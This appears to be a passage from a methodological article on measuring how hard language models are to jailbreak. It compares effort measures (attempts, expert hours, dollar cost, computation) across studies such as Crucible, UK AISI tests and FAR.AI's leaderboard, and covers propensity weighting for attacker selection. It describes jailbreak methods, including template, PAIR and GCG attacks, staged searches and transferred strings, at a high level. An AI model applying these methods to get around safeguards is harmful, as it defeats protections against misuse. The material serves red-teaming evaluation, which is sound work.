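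χ²(0.025; 2B) / 2E to χ²(0.975; 2B + 2) / 2E,

where χ²(q; k) is the value that a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom stays below with probability q. For 30 breaks, this means dividing 20.2 and 42.8 by the effort.

Suppose participants break two invented models, Oak and Pine, 30 times each. Oak is a chatbot that answers within seconds. Pine is an agent that operates a screen, so each attempt takes about 15 minutes.

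| | Oak | Pine |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | 30 | 30 |
| Attempts | 1,500 | 600 |
| Hours of work | 60 | 150 |
| Breaks per 100 attempts (95% interval) | 2.0 (1.3–2.9) | 5.0 (3.4–7.1) |
| Breaks per hour (95% interval) | 0.50 (0.34–0.71) | 0.20 (0.13–0.29) |

Oak is harder to break than Pine per attempt but easier per hour. The two models' intervals don't overlap on either measure, so the difference in ranking isn't due to chance.

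If all effort is converted to money, the ranking depends on how much an hour of the attacker's time is worth. Suppose each attempt costs 50 cents in fees, so that breaking Oak takes $25 in fees and two hours of work, while breaking Pine takes $10 and five hours. Pine is cheaper to break for attackers whose time is worth less than $5 an hour, including anyone who leaves the work to a script, and Oak is cheaper for those whose time is worth more.

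The Poisson formula also applies to models that nobody has broken. The chance of seeing no breaks is e^(−λE), which falls to 5% when λE = −ln 0.05, or about 3. With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore below 3/E, and the average effort per break is above E/3. Ninety hours without a break support a claim of at least 30 hours per break, while nine hours support a claim of only three, even though a leaderboard may show both results as 0%.

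Clustering makes these intervals too narrow, as it does for success rates, and a cluster bootstrap is safer when there are enough attackers.

### Attempts on Crucible

Crucible is a platform where people try to extract hidden tokens from systems built around language models. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 of its challenges. They report a success rate of 69.5% for automated attacks and 47.6% for manual ones.

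The two published success rates are calculated over pairs of one person and one challenge, not over attempts, and a pair counts as a success if the person ever solved the challenge. Only 4,214 individual attempts, or 1.97%, succeeded. People used automation in 347 pairs, combining it with manual work in more than half of them, and solved the challenge in 241. They solved it in about 2,990 of the roughly 6,280 purely manual pairs. The paper's figure of 5.2% for users who employed automation is also a share of pairs, not of users.

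A pair can contain any number of attempts. Mulla and colleagues give an average of 472.5 attempts for an automated session and 8.0 for a manual one. The first figure can't be the average for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. If the manual average is right, the 18,944 manual sessions contain about 151,600 attempts, which leaves at most about 62,700 for the automated sessions, or about 72 each.

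By that rough estimate, people who used automation needed about 260 attempts per solved challenge, and people who worked by hand needed about 50. Those who used automation were more likely to solve a given challenge, even though each attempt was only about a fifth as likely to succeed, because scripts let them make many more attempts with little effort. A 0.4% chance repeated 300 times gives a 70% chance of at least one success, while a 2% chance repeated 32 times gives 48%.

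The comparison doesn't show that automation caused the higher success rate. Mulla and colleagues first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so the "automated" label partly reflects persistence. They also note that few people write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in minutes. This could bias the comparison in either direction, because people who automate tend to face harder challenges, which lowers their success rate, but also tend to be more committed, which raises it.

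Attempts are easy to log, and they suit questions about services that limit each user's requests. They are also easy to manipulate. A participant who practices on an open model and submits only the finished attack makes the target look weak. Flooding a model with feeble messages makes it look strong, and a developer's supporters could do this on purpose.

An equal number of requests may not mean equal effort. *Fair ASR* (2026) compared 11 automated attacks under shared limits on requests to the target and found that the ranking of the attacks depended on the limit. It acknowledges that counting requests leaves out the length of the texts, the price of the service and the manual work of writing templates. An attack can also make fewer requests to the target by making more to the model that writes the attack.

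### Hours on the clock and hours of work

Measuring effort in hours can capture thinking time that a count of attempts misses, but logs record that time poorly. Mulla and colleagues measured the time from a person's first attempt at a challenge to their successful one, including nights and holidays. On one challenge, manual solvers took 321 hours on average, while people who used automation took 0.6 hours. But the median was lower for manual solvers, at 3.9 minutes compared with 25.8 minutes for those who used automation. A few people who left and came back weeks later could easily have produced the high manual average.

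Adding up session lengths comes closer to measuring working time. Mulla and colleagues end a session when more than five minutes pass between attempts. This excludes long breaks such as holidays, but it also excludes time spent working out an attack away from the screen. Self-reported hours would include that time, but participants may misremember, and testers paid by the hour have a reason to round up.

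Professional testers can record their hours more carefully. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first system, because a publicly known attack worked, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack.

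UK AISI describes this as a roughly fortyfold difference in effort. The figure is very uncertain if it rests on one successful search per system. If the chance of success per hour is constant, a single success after seven hours is compatible with a true average of about 2 to 280 hours. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two systems then runs from about 1 to 1,600. The second system also required a new attack, which is further evidence that it was harder to break, but the fortyfold figure is an unreliable estimate of how much harder.

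Expert time also varies with the type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of UK AISI's red team, the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. This thirtyfold gap within one model is almost as large as the gap between the two systems. A ranking by hours therefore has to compare models on the same category of request.

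UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests on GPT-5.5, released in 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The drop from the earlier seven hours isn't evidence that safeguards had become slightly weaker, because the earlier test concerned biology and this one concerned hacking. OpenAI later reported in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and attacks by internal and external testers, but this comparison can't be converted into hours.

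An hour of expert effort includes both human and machine work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI's testers using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until a system complied. The testers may also know more than an outsider could. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some protections so they could examine the parts separately. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

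### The price of a universal jailbreak

Computer time, fees and labour can be compared by converting them all to money. FAR.AI's leaderboard is the most detailed attempt to do this so far. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer composed another 500 by hand.

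Running every variant on every harmful request would have been too expensive, so they tested in three stages, separately for each model and each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber):

1. Each variant faced 8 requests and advanced if it worked on at least half.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and again had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining variants faced all 72 requests in the domain, and those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal.

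| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost per jailbreak found at random | Cost of finding just one, median domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $164 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $393 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | above $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are the source of the published claim that both weaker models broke for under $300. They are averages, the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak faces a different cost, which Timm and colleagues estimate roughly as

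price per test × tests per variant × variants tried before a success × a correction for near-duplicates.

The hypothetical attacker tries variants in random order, tests each on 8 requests, drops those that fail more than half, and runs the rest on 103 requests. That is enough to distinguish a variant that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with conventional error rates. The last factor raises the effort estimate when the successful variants share most of their building blocks, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten unrelated tricks.

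The average cost per jailbreak and the cost of finding just one can rank the same targets differently. For Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* names cyber as the weakest domain, at an average of $24 per jailbreak. But among the four domains where the search succeeded, finding just one costs the most in cyber, at $206, and the least in chemical, at $102. Neither the random nor the expert search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, so the $58 doesn't buy help in every domain.

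The dollar cost of an attack also depends on what the developer charges. The calculation multiplies the number of tests by the model's fees, so a developer that doubled its prices would double its model's measured robustness without improving any safeguards. Higher fees deter some attackers, but not those who use stolen accounts. Reporting the number of tests next to the dollar figure would separate the effect of fees from the effect of safeguards.

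The dollar figures are for the random search. Expert guidance raised the share of variants that became universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.5's share was still higher, but the ratio between the two fell from 3.5 to 1.7. The published prices don't include the time the expert spent choosing which building blocks to combine, or the cost of building the toolkit.

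### What the $14,000 bound means

The costs per success for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are censored because no attack broke either model. Timm and colleagues therefore divided by about 3, the upper bound on the number of successes when none are observed. The resulting $14,200 is about a third of the $42,500 that their calculation implies for testing the whole pool.

They write that, if a jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much. But the bound applies to the average cost. If the average were exactly $14,200 and each variant were equally likely to work, 63% of attackers would succeed before spending that amount, and a lucky one would succeed on the first variant. The bound also leaves room for many working attacks. Finding none among 1,000 random variants limits the share that work to about 0.3%, which could still be 300,000 in a pool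 of 100 million.

The $14,200 lower bound looks too high for the attacker that the method describes. A hopeless variant should take this attacker 8 tests, compared with 103 for one who skips the first check, so this attacker's lower bound should be about 13 times smaller. Yet Timm and colleagues give the same amount for both attackers and for every model, even though fees differ. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who skips the first check, the same formula gives about $1,100 for the attacker who runs it.

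Actual spending suggests a bound of similar size. The random search on Gemini 3.1 Pro found eighteen jailbreaks at $278 each, so it cost about $5,000. If a search at that cost had found nothing, it would have supported a bound of about $1,700. With a bound of $1,100, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still rank above the other two models, but their advertised lead of more than a hundredfold would shrink to about sevenfold over Grok 4.5 in its median domain.

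### Computation

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply the work factor to language models. They measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens, or pieces of text. For each attack, they add up the operations used by the target, the judge and any model that helps write the attack.

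Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks on open models, with up to ten steps per request. The one that needs the least computation picks a ready-made template at random. PAIR has another language model rewrite the request after each refusal. GCG tests 128 candidate strings at every step, so it needs far more computation per step. A *risk-compute curve* shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded as the average computation per request increases. They summarise each curve by the amount of computation at which the attack has succeeded on half the requests.

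The unit used to measure effort can change the ranking of both attacks and models. Against Qwen3-4B, the PAIR attack succeeded on 98% of requests within ten steps and the template attack on 86%, but the template attack needed about a third less computation to succeed on half of them. Within ten steps, PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests against Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, and 79% against the final version of Tulu 3, another open model. SafeRL therefore looks slightly more robust than Tulu 3 when effort is measured in steps. It looks less robust when effort is measured in computation, because PAIR needed 45 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests against SafeRL and 72 trillion against Tulu 3.

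Part of that last difference arises because Tulu 3 has twice as many parameters, so each of its responses takes more computation. Similarly, GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break half the requests on Qwen2.5 7B as on the 0.5B version, partly because each step on the larger model takes more computation. The larger model was also somewhat more resistant to GCG, whose success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. Its advantage against templates was much smaller, with the success rate falling from 99% to 94%.

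The absolute figures from Ehghaghi and colleagues need caution, and comparisons within one attack are probably safer. At the text lengths they give, one verdict by their judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, should take about 32 trillion operations. Yet they report only 8.2 trillion for breaking half the requests on the smallest model, including verdicts.

Computation is a precise measure of effort for scripted attacks, but it is nearly useless for a public competition, where people do most of the work in their heads and developers keep the sizes of their models secret. Attackers can also run the computation on another machine. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on the 0.5B model and sent them to Qwen3-8B, where the attack succeeded on 15% of requests. A log kept by the target's developer would record only the final step, which takes little computation.

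### Other attackers and other toolkits

All these measures are open to the objection that the effort one attacker needs with one toolkit is not what every attacker needs. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, withstood FAR.AI's search. But before GPT-5.6 was released, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed those attacks, and UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also refers to a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

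FAR.AI's toolkit couldn't have found every such attack, because it excluded methods that adapt to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues accept that their prices assume their own tools, and claim only that the relative comparison is meaningful for other attackers. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. There is no fixed rate for converting those GPU hours into the few hours UK AISI's experts needed, because the experts used knowledge that a search program may lack.

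Even the order of models may not carry over to other attackers, so this has to be tested. FAR.AI's random and expert variants gave similar rankings of which combinations of model and domain were weakest, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the comparison covers only two models and both searches used the same building blocks. Timm and colleagues found the same order of models when they varied the settings of their cost formula, but this doesn't test a different kind of attack.

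Ehghaghi and colleagues did compare different kinds, and the order of two models changed:

| Attack | Computation to break half the requests on Qwen3-4B | On Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 21.2 trillion operations | 24.5 trillion |
| PAIR | 31.3 trillion | 44.8 trillion |
| GCG | not reached in ten steps | 189.0 trillion |

The extra safety training made the model harder to break with templates and PAIR but easier to break with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on attacks in ordinary language, which GCG's strings don't resemble.

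One reasonable response is to rank models by the attack that takes the least effort on each, since an attacker who has all three would use that one. For both models this is the template attack, so SafeRL ranks slightly higher. Adding toolkits can only lower this minimum. A successful search therefore gives an upper bound on the effort needed by anyone with the same tools and skills, while a failed search gives a lower bound only for the toolkit that failed. A ranking that combines upper and lower bounds should name the toolkits behind each figure and test every model with the same set.

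The attack that takes the least effort still depends on the attacker. GCG needs access to a model's internal calculations, so attackers can't use it directly against a closed model, and paying for API requests doesn't give a novice an expert's experience. The effort also falls once someone publishes a working attack. Finding the jailbreak in UK AISI's test took seven hours, but if it were published, others could copy the text and use it until the developer blocked it.

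## Correcting for attackers' choice of target

However effort is measured, a comparison of two models also depends on who attacked them. Suppose 2,000 people each make one attack on either Aspen or Beech, two hypothetical models. Most experts pick Aspen, which is known as a difficult target, and most novices pick Beech.

| | Experts | Novices | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | 80 breaks in 800 attempts (10%) | 4 in 200 (2%) | 84 in 1,000 (8.4%) |
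| Beech | 15 in 100 (15%) | 27 in 900 (3%) | 42 in 1,000 (4.2%) |

A leaderboard would show Aspen as twice as easy to break as Beech, yet both experts and novices succeed more often against Beech. The order reverses in the totals because 80% of Aspen's attackers are experts, compared with 10% of Beech's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Expertise is a *confounder* because it affects both which model people attack and whether they succeed.

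### Two ways to correct the rates

*Standardisation* applies each group's success rate to one common mix of attackers. Experts are 900 of the 2,000 people (45%) and novices are 1,100 (55%), so the standardised rates are

Aspen: 0.45 × 10% + 0.55 × 2% = 5.6%

Beech: 0.45 × 15% + 0.55 × 3% = 8.4%.

These are the rates we would expect if all 2,000 people had attacked Aspen, or if all of them had attacked Beech.

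*Inverse propensity weighting* gives the same result by counting some attackers more than others. The *propensity score* is the probability that an attacker with given traits attacks a given model. Of the 900 experts, 800 chose Aspen, so an expert's propensity for Aspen is 8/9. Each of those 800 gets a weight of 9/8, the inverse of the propensity, so together they represent all 900 experts.

| Model | Group | Propensity | Weight | Weighted breaks | Weighted attempts |
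|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | Experts | 8/9 | 9/8 | 90 | 900 |
| Aspen | Novices | 2/11 | 5.5 | 22 | 1,100 |
| Beech | Experts | 1/9 | 9 | 135 | 900 |
| Beech | Novices | 9/11 | 11/9 | 33 | 1,100 |

Aspen has 112 weighted breaks in 2,000 weighted attempts, or 5.6%, and Beech has 168, or 8.4%.

Both corrections are for a crowd that is 45% experts, which is the share this contest happened to attract. An organiser who worries mainly about professionals could compare the experts' rates alone. The order here would be the same for any mix of attackers, because Beech is weaker against both groups. For Fir and Hazel, the invented models from the discussion of stopping rules, the order depends on the mix. Hazel is easier to break if more than one attacker in eleven is skilled, and Fir is easier if fewer are. Whoever ranks the models has to choose the mix, which is part of what Chouldechova and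 colleagues call the conditions.

The raw rates are still useful. If experts keep preferring Aspen after the contest, 8.4% is a fair estimate of how often attacks on it will succeed.

### One score for many traits

A small table is enough for two groups of attackers. Real attackers differ in many ways, though, and a table with a cell for every combination of traits would be mostly empty. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) proves that one number can replace the whole list of traits. That number is the propensity score, which here is the probability that an attacker with given traits takes on the model. Among attackers with the same score, every trait that went into the score has the same distribution in those who took on the model as in those who did not.

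For example, veterans who work by hand and newcomers who use scripts might both have a 30% chance of attacking Aspen. Among people with that score, 30% of each group attack it, so the ratio of veterans to newcomers is the same among those who attack Aspen as among those who don't. The analyst can then compare Aspen's attackers directly with the others who have that score.

Rosenbaum and Rubin treat the problem as one of missing data. Each person would have had some result against each model, but the log contains only the result for the model they chose. The propensity score solves this under a condition they call *strong ignorability*. Among people with the same recorded traits, the choice of model must be unrelated to how they would have fared against either one, and people with any given traits must have some chance of choosing each model. In a randomised experiment, the organiser knows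 the propensity scores and knows that nothing else influenced the choice. In an open contest, the analyst has to estimate the scores, usually by logistic regression, and can't be sure that the log contains every trait that mattered.

Economists have checked propensity scores against a known answer. The National Supported Work Demonstration, an American job-training programme, assigned applicants at random, so researchers could measure its effect reliably. In 1986, Lalonde replaced the randomised control group with people from outside the experiment to test whether statistical corrections would recover the same effect. *Causal Effects in Non-Experimental Studies* reports that propensity scores succeeded on these data. This is encouraging, but it required comparison groups that overlapped and a record of the traits that determined who got the job training. A competition log contains attackers'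 earlier results but often nothing about the attackers' own training or occupation.

### What a real log requires

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a propensity analysis of a red-teaming log. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that many decisions in building language models are questions about cause and effect. The closest study, *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026), examines ordinary usage logs. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and also rate its summaries more generously, so differences in average ratings partly reflect differences between readers. Jin and Syrgkanis assume that the log doesn't record the trait behind the choice, so reweighting can't remove the bias. They prove that a small randomised experiment, combined with rerunning the models on stored inputs, is enough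 to compare the models, and they use the large log only to make the estimates more precise.

An analyst who does want to reweight a competition log needs a propensity for every model. If a participant can choose any of 13 models as the next target, the 13 probabilities must add up to 1. *Multinomial logistic regression* ensures this:

eⱼ(x) = exp(βⱼ·x) / Σₖ exp(βₖ·x).

Here x is the list of the attacker's traits, and the coefficients βⱼ describe how those traits make model j more or less attractive. The corrected success rate for model j is

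μ̂ⱼ = Σ Yᵢ/eⱼ(xᵢ) ÷ Σ 1/eⱼ(xᵢ),

where both sums cover the decisions to attack model j, and Yᵢ is 1 for a break and 0 otherwise.

A separate logistic regression for each model is enough if the analyst only needs to know whether each person ever attacked that model. Most models in the 2026 prompt injection competition had 130 to 160 attackers out of 464 participants. The average propensity for such a model is therefore about 30%, and its attackers would have an average weight of about 3.

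The traits in x have to date from before the decision. Several plausible ones are available in a log or easy to collect:

- *Past record.* Earlier breaks and attempts on other targets are the most direct sign of skill. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which analyses 38,961 attacks, estimates how effective each participant was from how harmful a response they could obtain. In a propensity model, such an estimate should use only attacks made before the decision, or the outcome under study would enter its own correction.
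- *Entry date and experience.* A model that joins late meets practised attackers.
- *Scenario.* Some scenarios are easier than others, and people may prefer particular models for them.
- *Tools.* People who use scripts may choose different targets from those who type by hand. The time between attempts often shows which they are doing.

Traits that affect only the choice of target should be left out of x. In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave the models random false names that differed between participants. They listed the models alphabetically by false name and preselected the first. A model's place on the list could influence who attacked it but not whether the attack worked. Including it in x would make the weights more uneven without removing any bias.

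The false names also made it hard to choose a model by reputation, so most participants' first targets were probably close to random. Confounding would grow as participants learned which models were easy to break. An analyst could test this by ranking the models using only each participant's attacks on their first target, then comparing the result with the full ranking.

### Weighting decisions rather than attempts

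Each person attacked Aspen or Beech only once, so each choice of model led to exactly one attempt. In a real log, one choice can lead to fifty attempts. The propensity should describe only the choice, because the number of attempts depends partly on how hard the model is to break.

Estimating propensities from attempts can lead an analyst to correct for a preference that doesn't exist. Suppose skilled attackers have a 25% chance of breaking Fir on each attempt and a 50% chance of breaking Hazel, while unskilled attackers have a 5% chance against Fir and 2.5% against Hazel. If 100 skilled and 100 unskilled people attack each model, and everyone continues until their first break, both models face the same mix of attackers and no correction is needed. But the unskilled people need an average of 20 attempts on Fir and 40 on Hazel, so they make 4,000 of their 6,000 attempts on Hazel. An analyst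 who estimates propensities from attempts would conclude that they prefer Hazel, and would give each of their attempts on Fir twice the weight of one on Hazel.

After this correction, the attack success rate is 6.8% for both models, but the average attacker's chance of success is actually 15% against Fir and 26% against Hazel. The analyst has mistaken Hazel's resistance to unskilled attackers for a sign that they prefer to target it.

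To avoid this, the analyst gives each decision one weight and applies it to all the attempts that follow. The outcome should also be an event that can happen at most once per decision, such as a break within ten attempts. Survival curves can use the same weights, applied to each attacker in both the count of breaks and the count of people at risk.

### Choices that respond to earlier results

Attackers learn from their successes and failures and choose their next target accordingly. Suppose 400 people each attack one of two more invented models, Rowan and Willow, on Monday, and 160 of them achieve a break. They all choose again on Tuesday, when there are new scenarios. Three quarters of the 160 who succeeded choose Rowan, and three quarters of the other 240 choose Willow.

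| Tuesday's target | Successful on Monday | Unsuccessful on Monday | Raw rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | 36 breaks by 120 people (30%) | 6 by 60 (10%) | 23% | 18% |
| Willow | 24 by 40 (60%) | 36 by 180 (20%) | 27% | 36% |

The raw rates make the models look similar, even though people in both groups are twice as likely to break Willow. The weights depend on Monday's result. People who made the usual choice for their group have a propensity of 3/4 and a weight of 4/3, while those who made the unusual choice have a weight of 4.

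An ordinary regression that includes Monday's result would also work for Tuesday alone. It can fail when the question involves both days, such as how people would do on Tuesday if they had attacked Rowan on both days. The analyst has to account for Monday's result because it influences Tuesday's choice of target. But Monday's result also depends on Monday's target, so holding the result constant would hide part of that target's effect.

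*Marginal structural models* deal with this problem. James Robins and colleagues developed them for medical studies in which doctors change a treatment as the patient's condition changes. The analyst estimates the probability of each choice given everything that happened before it, and weights the person by

w = 1 / [P(choice 1 | traits) × P(choice 2 | traits, choice 1, result 1) × …].

In the weighted data, earlier results no longer predict later choices of target. A model with only the sequence of targets as input can then estimate what would happen if every attacker followed a given sequence.

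These weights grow quickly. Ten choices with a probability of 50% each give a weight of 1,024, so analysts usually *stabilise* the weights by replacing the 1 in the numerator with the probability of the same choices given only the earlier choices.

### Weighting for people who quit

Attackers who fail may also give up. Weights can correct a survival curve for this if the log records what made them leave. *Correcting for noncompliance and dependent censoring in an AIDS clinical trial* (Robins and Finkelstein, 2000) reanalysed a trial of two drugs for preventing a type of pneumonia. Patients assigned to one of the drugs, bactrim, went significantly longer before getting pneumonia, but their survival was not significantly different (p = 0.32). Many patients had stopped their treatment or switched to the other drug. Robins and Finkelstein ended each patient's record at the first stop or switch,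 then gave more weight to patients who had stayed on treatment despite resembling those who left. This produced evidence that bactrim improved survival. An attacker who drops one model for another is similar to a patient who switches drugs.

Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025), in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, set out the steps. In a competition, the analyst would fit a logistic regression to all the attempts and estimate qₖ, the chance that someone with a given history leaves after attempt k. A person still trying at attempt n then gets the weight

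W(n) = 1 / [(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ₋₁)].

Xuan and colleagues fit a separate regression for each treatment. In a competition, this would mean fitting one for each model, since people may stop attacking a hard model for different reasons than an easy one.

In an earlier example, fifty attackers had a 30% chance of success on each attempt, and fifty hopeless ones left after three failures. The Kaplan–Meier curve fell to 6% instead of the true 51%. Weighting cannot correct that curve, because none of the hopeless attackers remained to represent the rest. Suppose instead that ten of them continue to the tenth attempt, and that their past records show which group they belong to. The unweighted curve then ends at 28%. Each of the ten had a one-in-five chance of staying, so each gets a weight of 5, which raises the end of the curve to the correct 51%.

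The correction usually widens the confidence interval. In simulations by Xuan and colleagues, stabilised weights made the estimates more precise in most cases, but they could also increase the bias when the analyst assumed a constant treatment effect and the true effect changed over time. This matters for pairs of models like Larch and Maple, whose survival curves cross. Stabilising the weights for time alone does not affect a Kaplan–Meier curve, so the curve is safer than a single hazard ratio for such pairs.

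### Too few attackers of one kind

The requirement that every kind of attacker could have chosen every model is called *overlap*. If some attackers had no chance of choosing a model, no weighting of the attackers who did choose it can represent them. In the 2026 competition, for example, three models lacked image support, so comparisons with them have to leave out the computer-use scenarios. The 2025 challenge gave no points for breaking a model again on the same scenario, so its analysts would do best to count only decisions about model-scenario combinations that the attacker had not yet broken.

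Very small propensities also make the estimate unreliable. Suppose only 2 of the 900 experts attack Beech, and each gets a weight of 450. Beech's true corrected rate is still 8.4%, but the estimate will be about 1.7% if both experts fail, 24% if one succeeds and 47% if both do. If each has a 15% chance of succeeding, both will fail 72% of the time, and Beech will then look much more robust than Aspen.

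Analysts can detect this problem before they look at any outcomes. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, give a formula for how much uneven weights inflate the variance of a comparison. It is based on the *effective sample size*,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is the number of equally weighted people who would provide about as much information. In the original example, Aspen's 1,000 attackers are worth about 566 and Beech's about 424, so weighting roughly doubles the variance of the difference. If only two experts attack Beech, its 902 attackers are worth about 10.

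A common remedy is *trimming*, in which the analyst discards people with propensities close to 0 or 1. The result can depend heavily on the cut-off. The propensities for Aspen are 0.89 for experts and 0.18 for novices. A cut-off of 0.1, which keeps people between 0.1 and 0.9, retains everyone. A cut-off of 0.15 removes all the experts, and a cut-off of 0.2 removes the novices as well. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky note that there is little theory to guide the choice of cut-off, and mention a study where a cut-off of 0.1 removed 90% of the sample. In a contest with 22 models, each model has, on average, less than a 5% chance of being chosen as the next target, so a cut-off of 0.1 would discard nearly every decision.

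They propose *overlap weights* instead, which weight each person by the probability of having chosen the other model. Such weights can't exceed 1. If outcomes are equally variable in all groups, they also give the smallest variance in large samples of any weights that balance the groups. But every set of weights describes a different population, as the results for Aspen and Beech show (e is the propensity for Aspen):

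| Weight for Aspen's attackers | Weight for Beech's attackers | Whom the rates describe | Aspen | Beech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/e | 1/(1 − e) | Everyone | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| 1 | e/(1 − e) | People like Aspen's attackers | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| (1 − e)/e | 1 | People like Beech's attackers | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| 1 − e | e | People who might have chosen either | 4.8% | 7.2% |

In medicine, overlap weights emphasise people who might have received either treatment, who are often the most interesting group because doctors haven't settled on what is best for them. In a robustness ranking, the same weights may give little weight to the attackers who matter most. If only two experts attack Beech, experts get about 1% of the total weight, and the comparison is almost entirely about novices. An organiser should then report that the contest provides hardly any evidence on how well Beech resists experts.

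### Combining weights with predictions

Instead of weighting, an analyst can use a regression to predict mⱼ(x), the chance that an attacker with traits x breaks model j, and average the predictions over everybody. A *doubly robust* estimator does both:

μ̂ⱼ = (1/n) Σ mⱼ(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − mⱼ(xᵢ)] / eⱼ(xᵢ).

The first sum covers all n attackers. The second covers only those who attacked model j and uses their weighted prediction errors to correct the average. The estimate is right in large samples if either the predictions or the propensities are right.

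A poor regression for Aspen might leave out expertise and predict 8.4% for everyone. Experts then succeed 1.6 percentage points more often than predicted, and novices 6.4 points less often. With the right propensities, the correction is 0.45 × 1.6 − 0.55 × 6.4 = −2.8 points, which brings the estimate down from 8.4% to the true 5.6%. If the regression is right but the analyst wrongly sets every propensity to 50%, the regression's errors average zero within each group, so the estimate is again 5.6%. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is the raw rate of 8.4%.

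This protection can make estimates much less precise. Jin and Syrgkanis tested it on summaries by 20 models, using simulated logs and between 100 and 800 randomised records. For a regression trained only on the confounded log, the doubly robust correction reduced the typical error in a model's average score from 0.048 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a regression trained only on the randomised records, it raised the error from 0.084 to 0.161. The propensities were exact because the experimenters had set them, but each model had only 5 to 40 randomised records on average, each with a weight of 20, so the noise the correction added outweighed the bias it removed.

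A competition offers more records per model, but they come from few people. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples people instead of records, can show how precise the estimates still are. The analyst should re-estimate the propensities in each draw, since they are uncertain too.

### Attackers who share methods

Rosenbaum and Rubin also assume *no interference*, meaning that one person's result does not depend on which treatment other people receive. They mention competition for resources as one way this assumption can fail.

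In a red-teaming contest, it can fail because attackers share methods. Suppose someone finds an effective template while attacking Aspen and posts it in a chat room, where Beech's attackers copy it. Beech's success rate then depends on how many people attacked Aspen and how soon one of them found the template. With fewer people on Aspen, the same novices might have broken Beech 3% of the time instead of 10%. Weighting by attackers' traits can't distinguish the two situations. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that their participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others.

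*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a study of automated attacks, gives some idea of how much copying could matter. Attacks were about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed when the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded than when it had failed. The difference was about as large just after the defending model was updated as between updates, so a proven method seems to keep much of its value when the target changes somewhat. People who copy from each other may gain more or less than a program does.

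One partial remedy is to compare models only on attempts from the same day, when roughly the same attack methods are in circulation. The estimate then describes robustness against the methods attackers knew at the time. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on evaluating interactive AI systems, cites a more general method that Aronow and Samii developed in 2017 for an experiment on a social network. Such methods require a record of who could have influenced whom, but a competition log does not show who read which chat room.

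### Confounders missing from the log

No test can show that the log contains every confounder, but an analyst can look for signs that one is missing. After weighting, Aspen's and Beech's attackers should have done equally well against a third model that both groups attacked earlier. If Aspen's attackers did better, they are probably still more skilled in some way that the weights do not correct for. This check works only if the propensity model did not use those earlier results.

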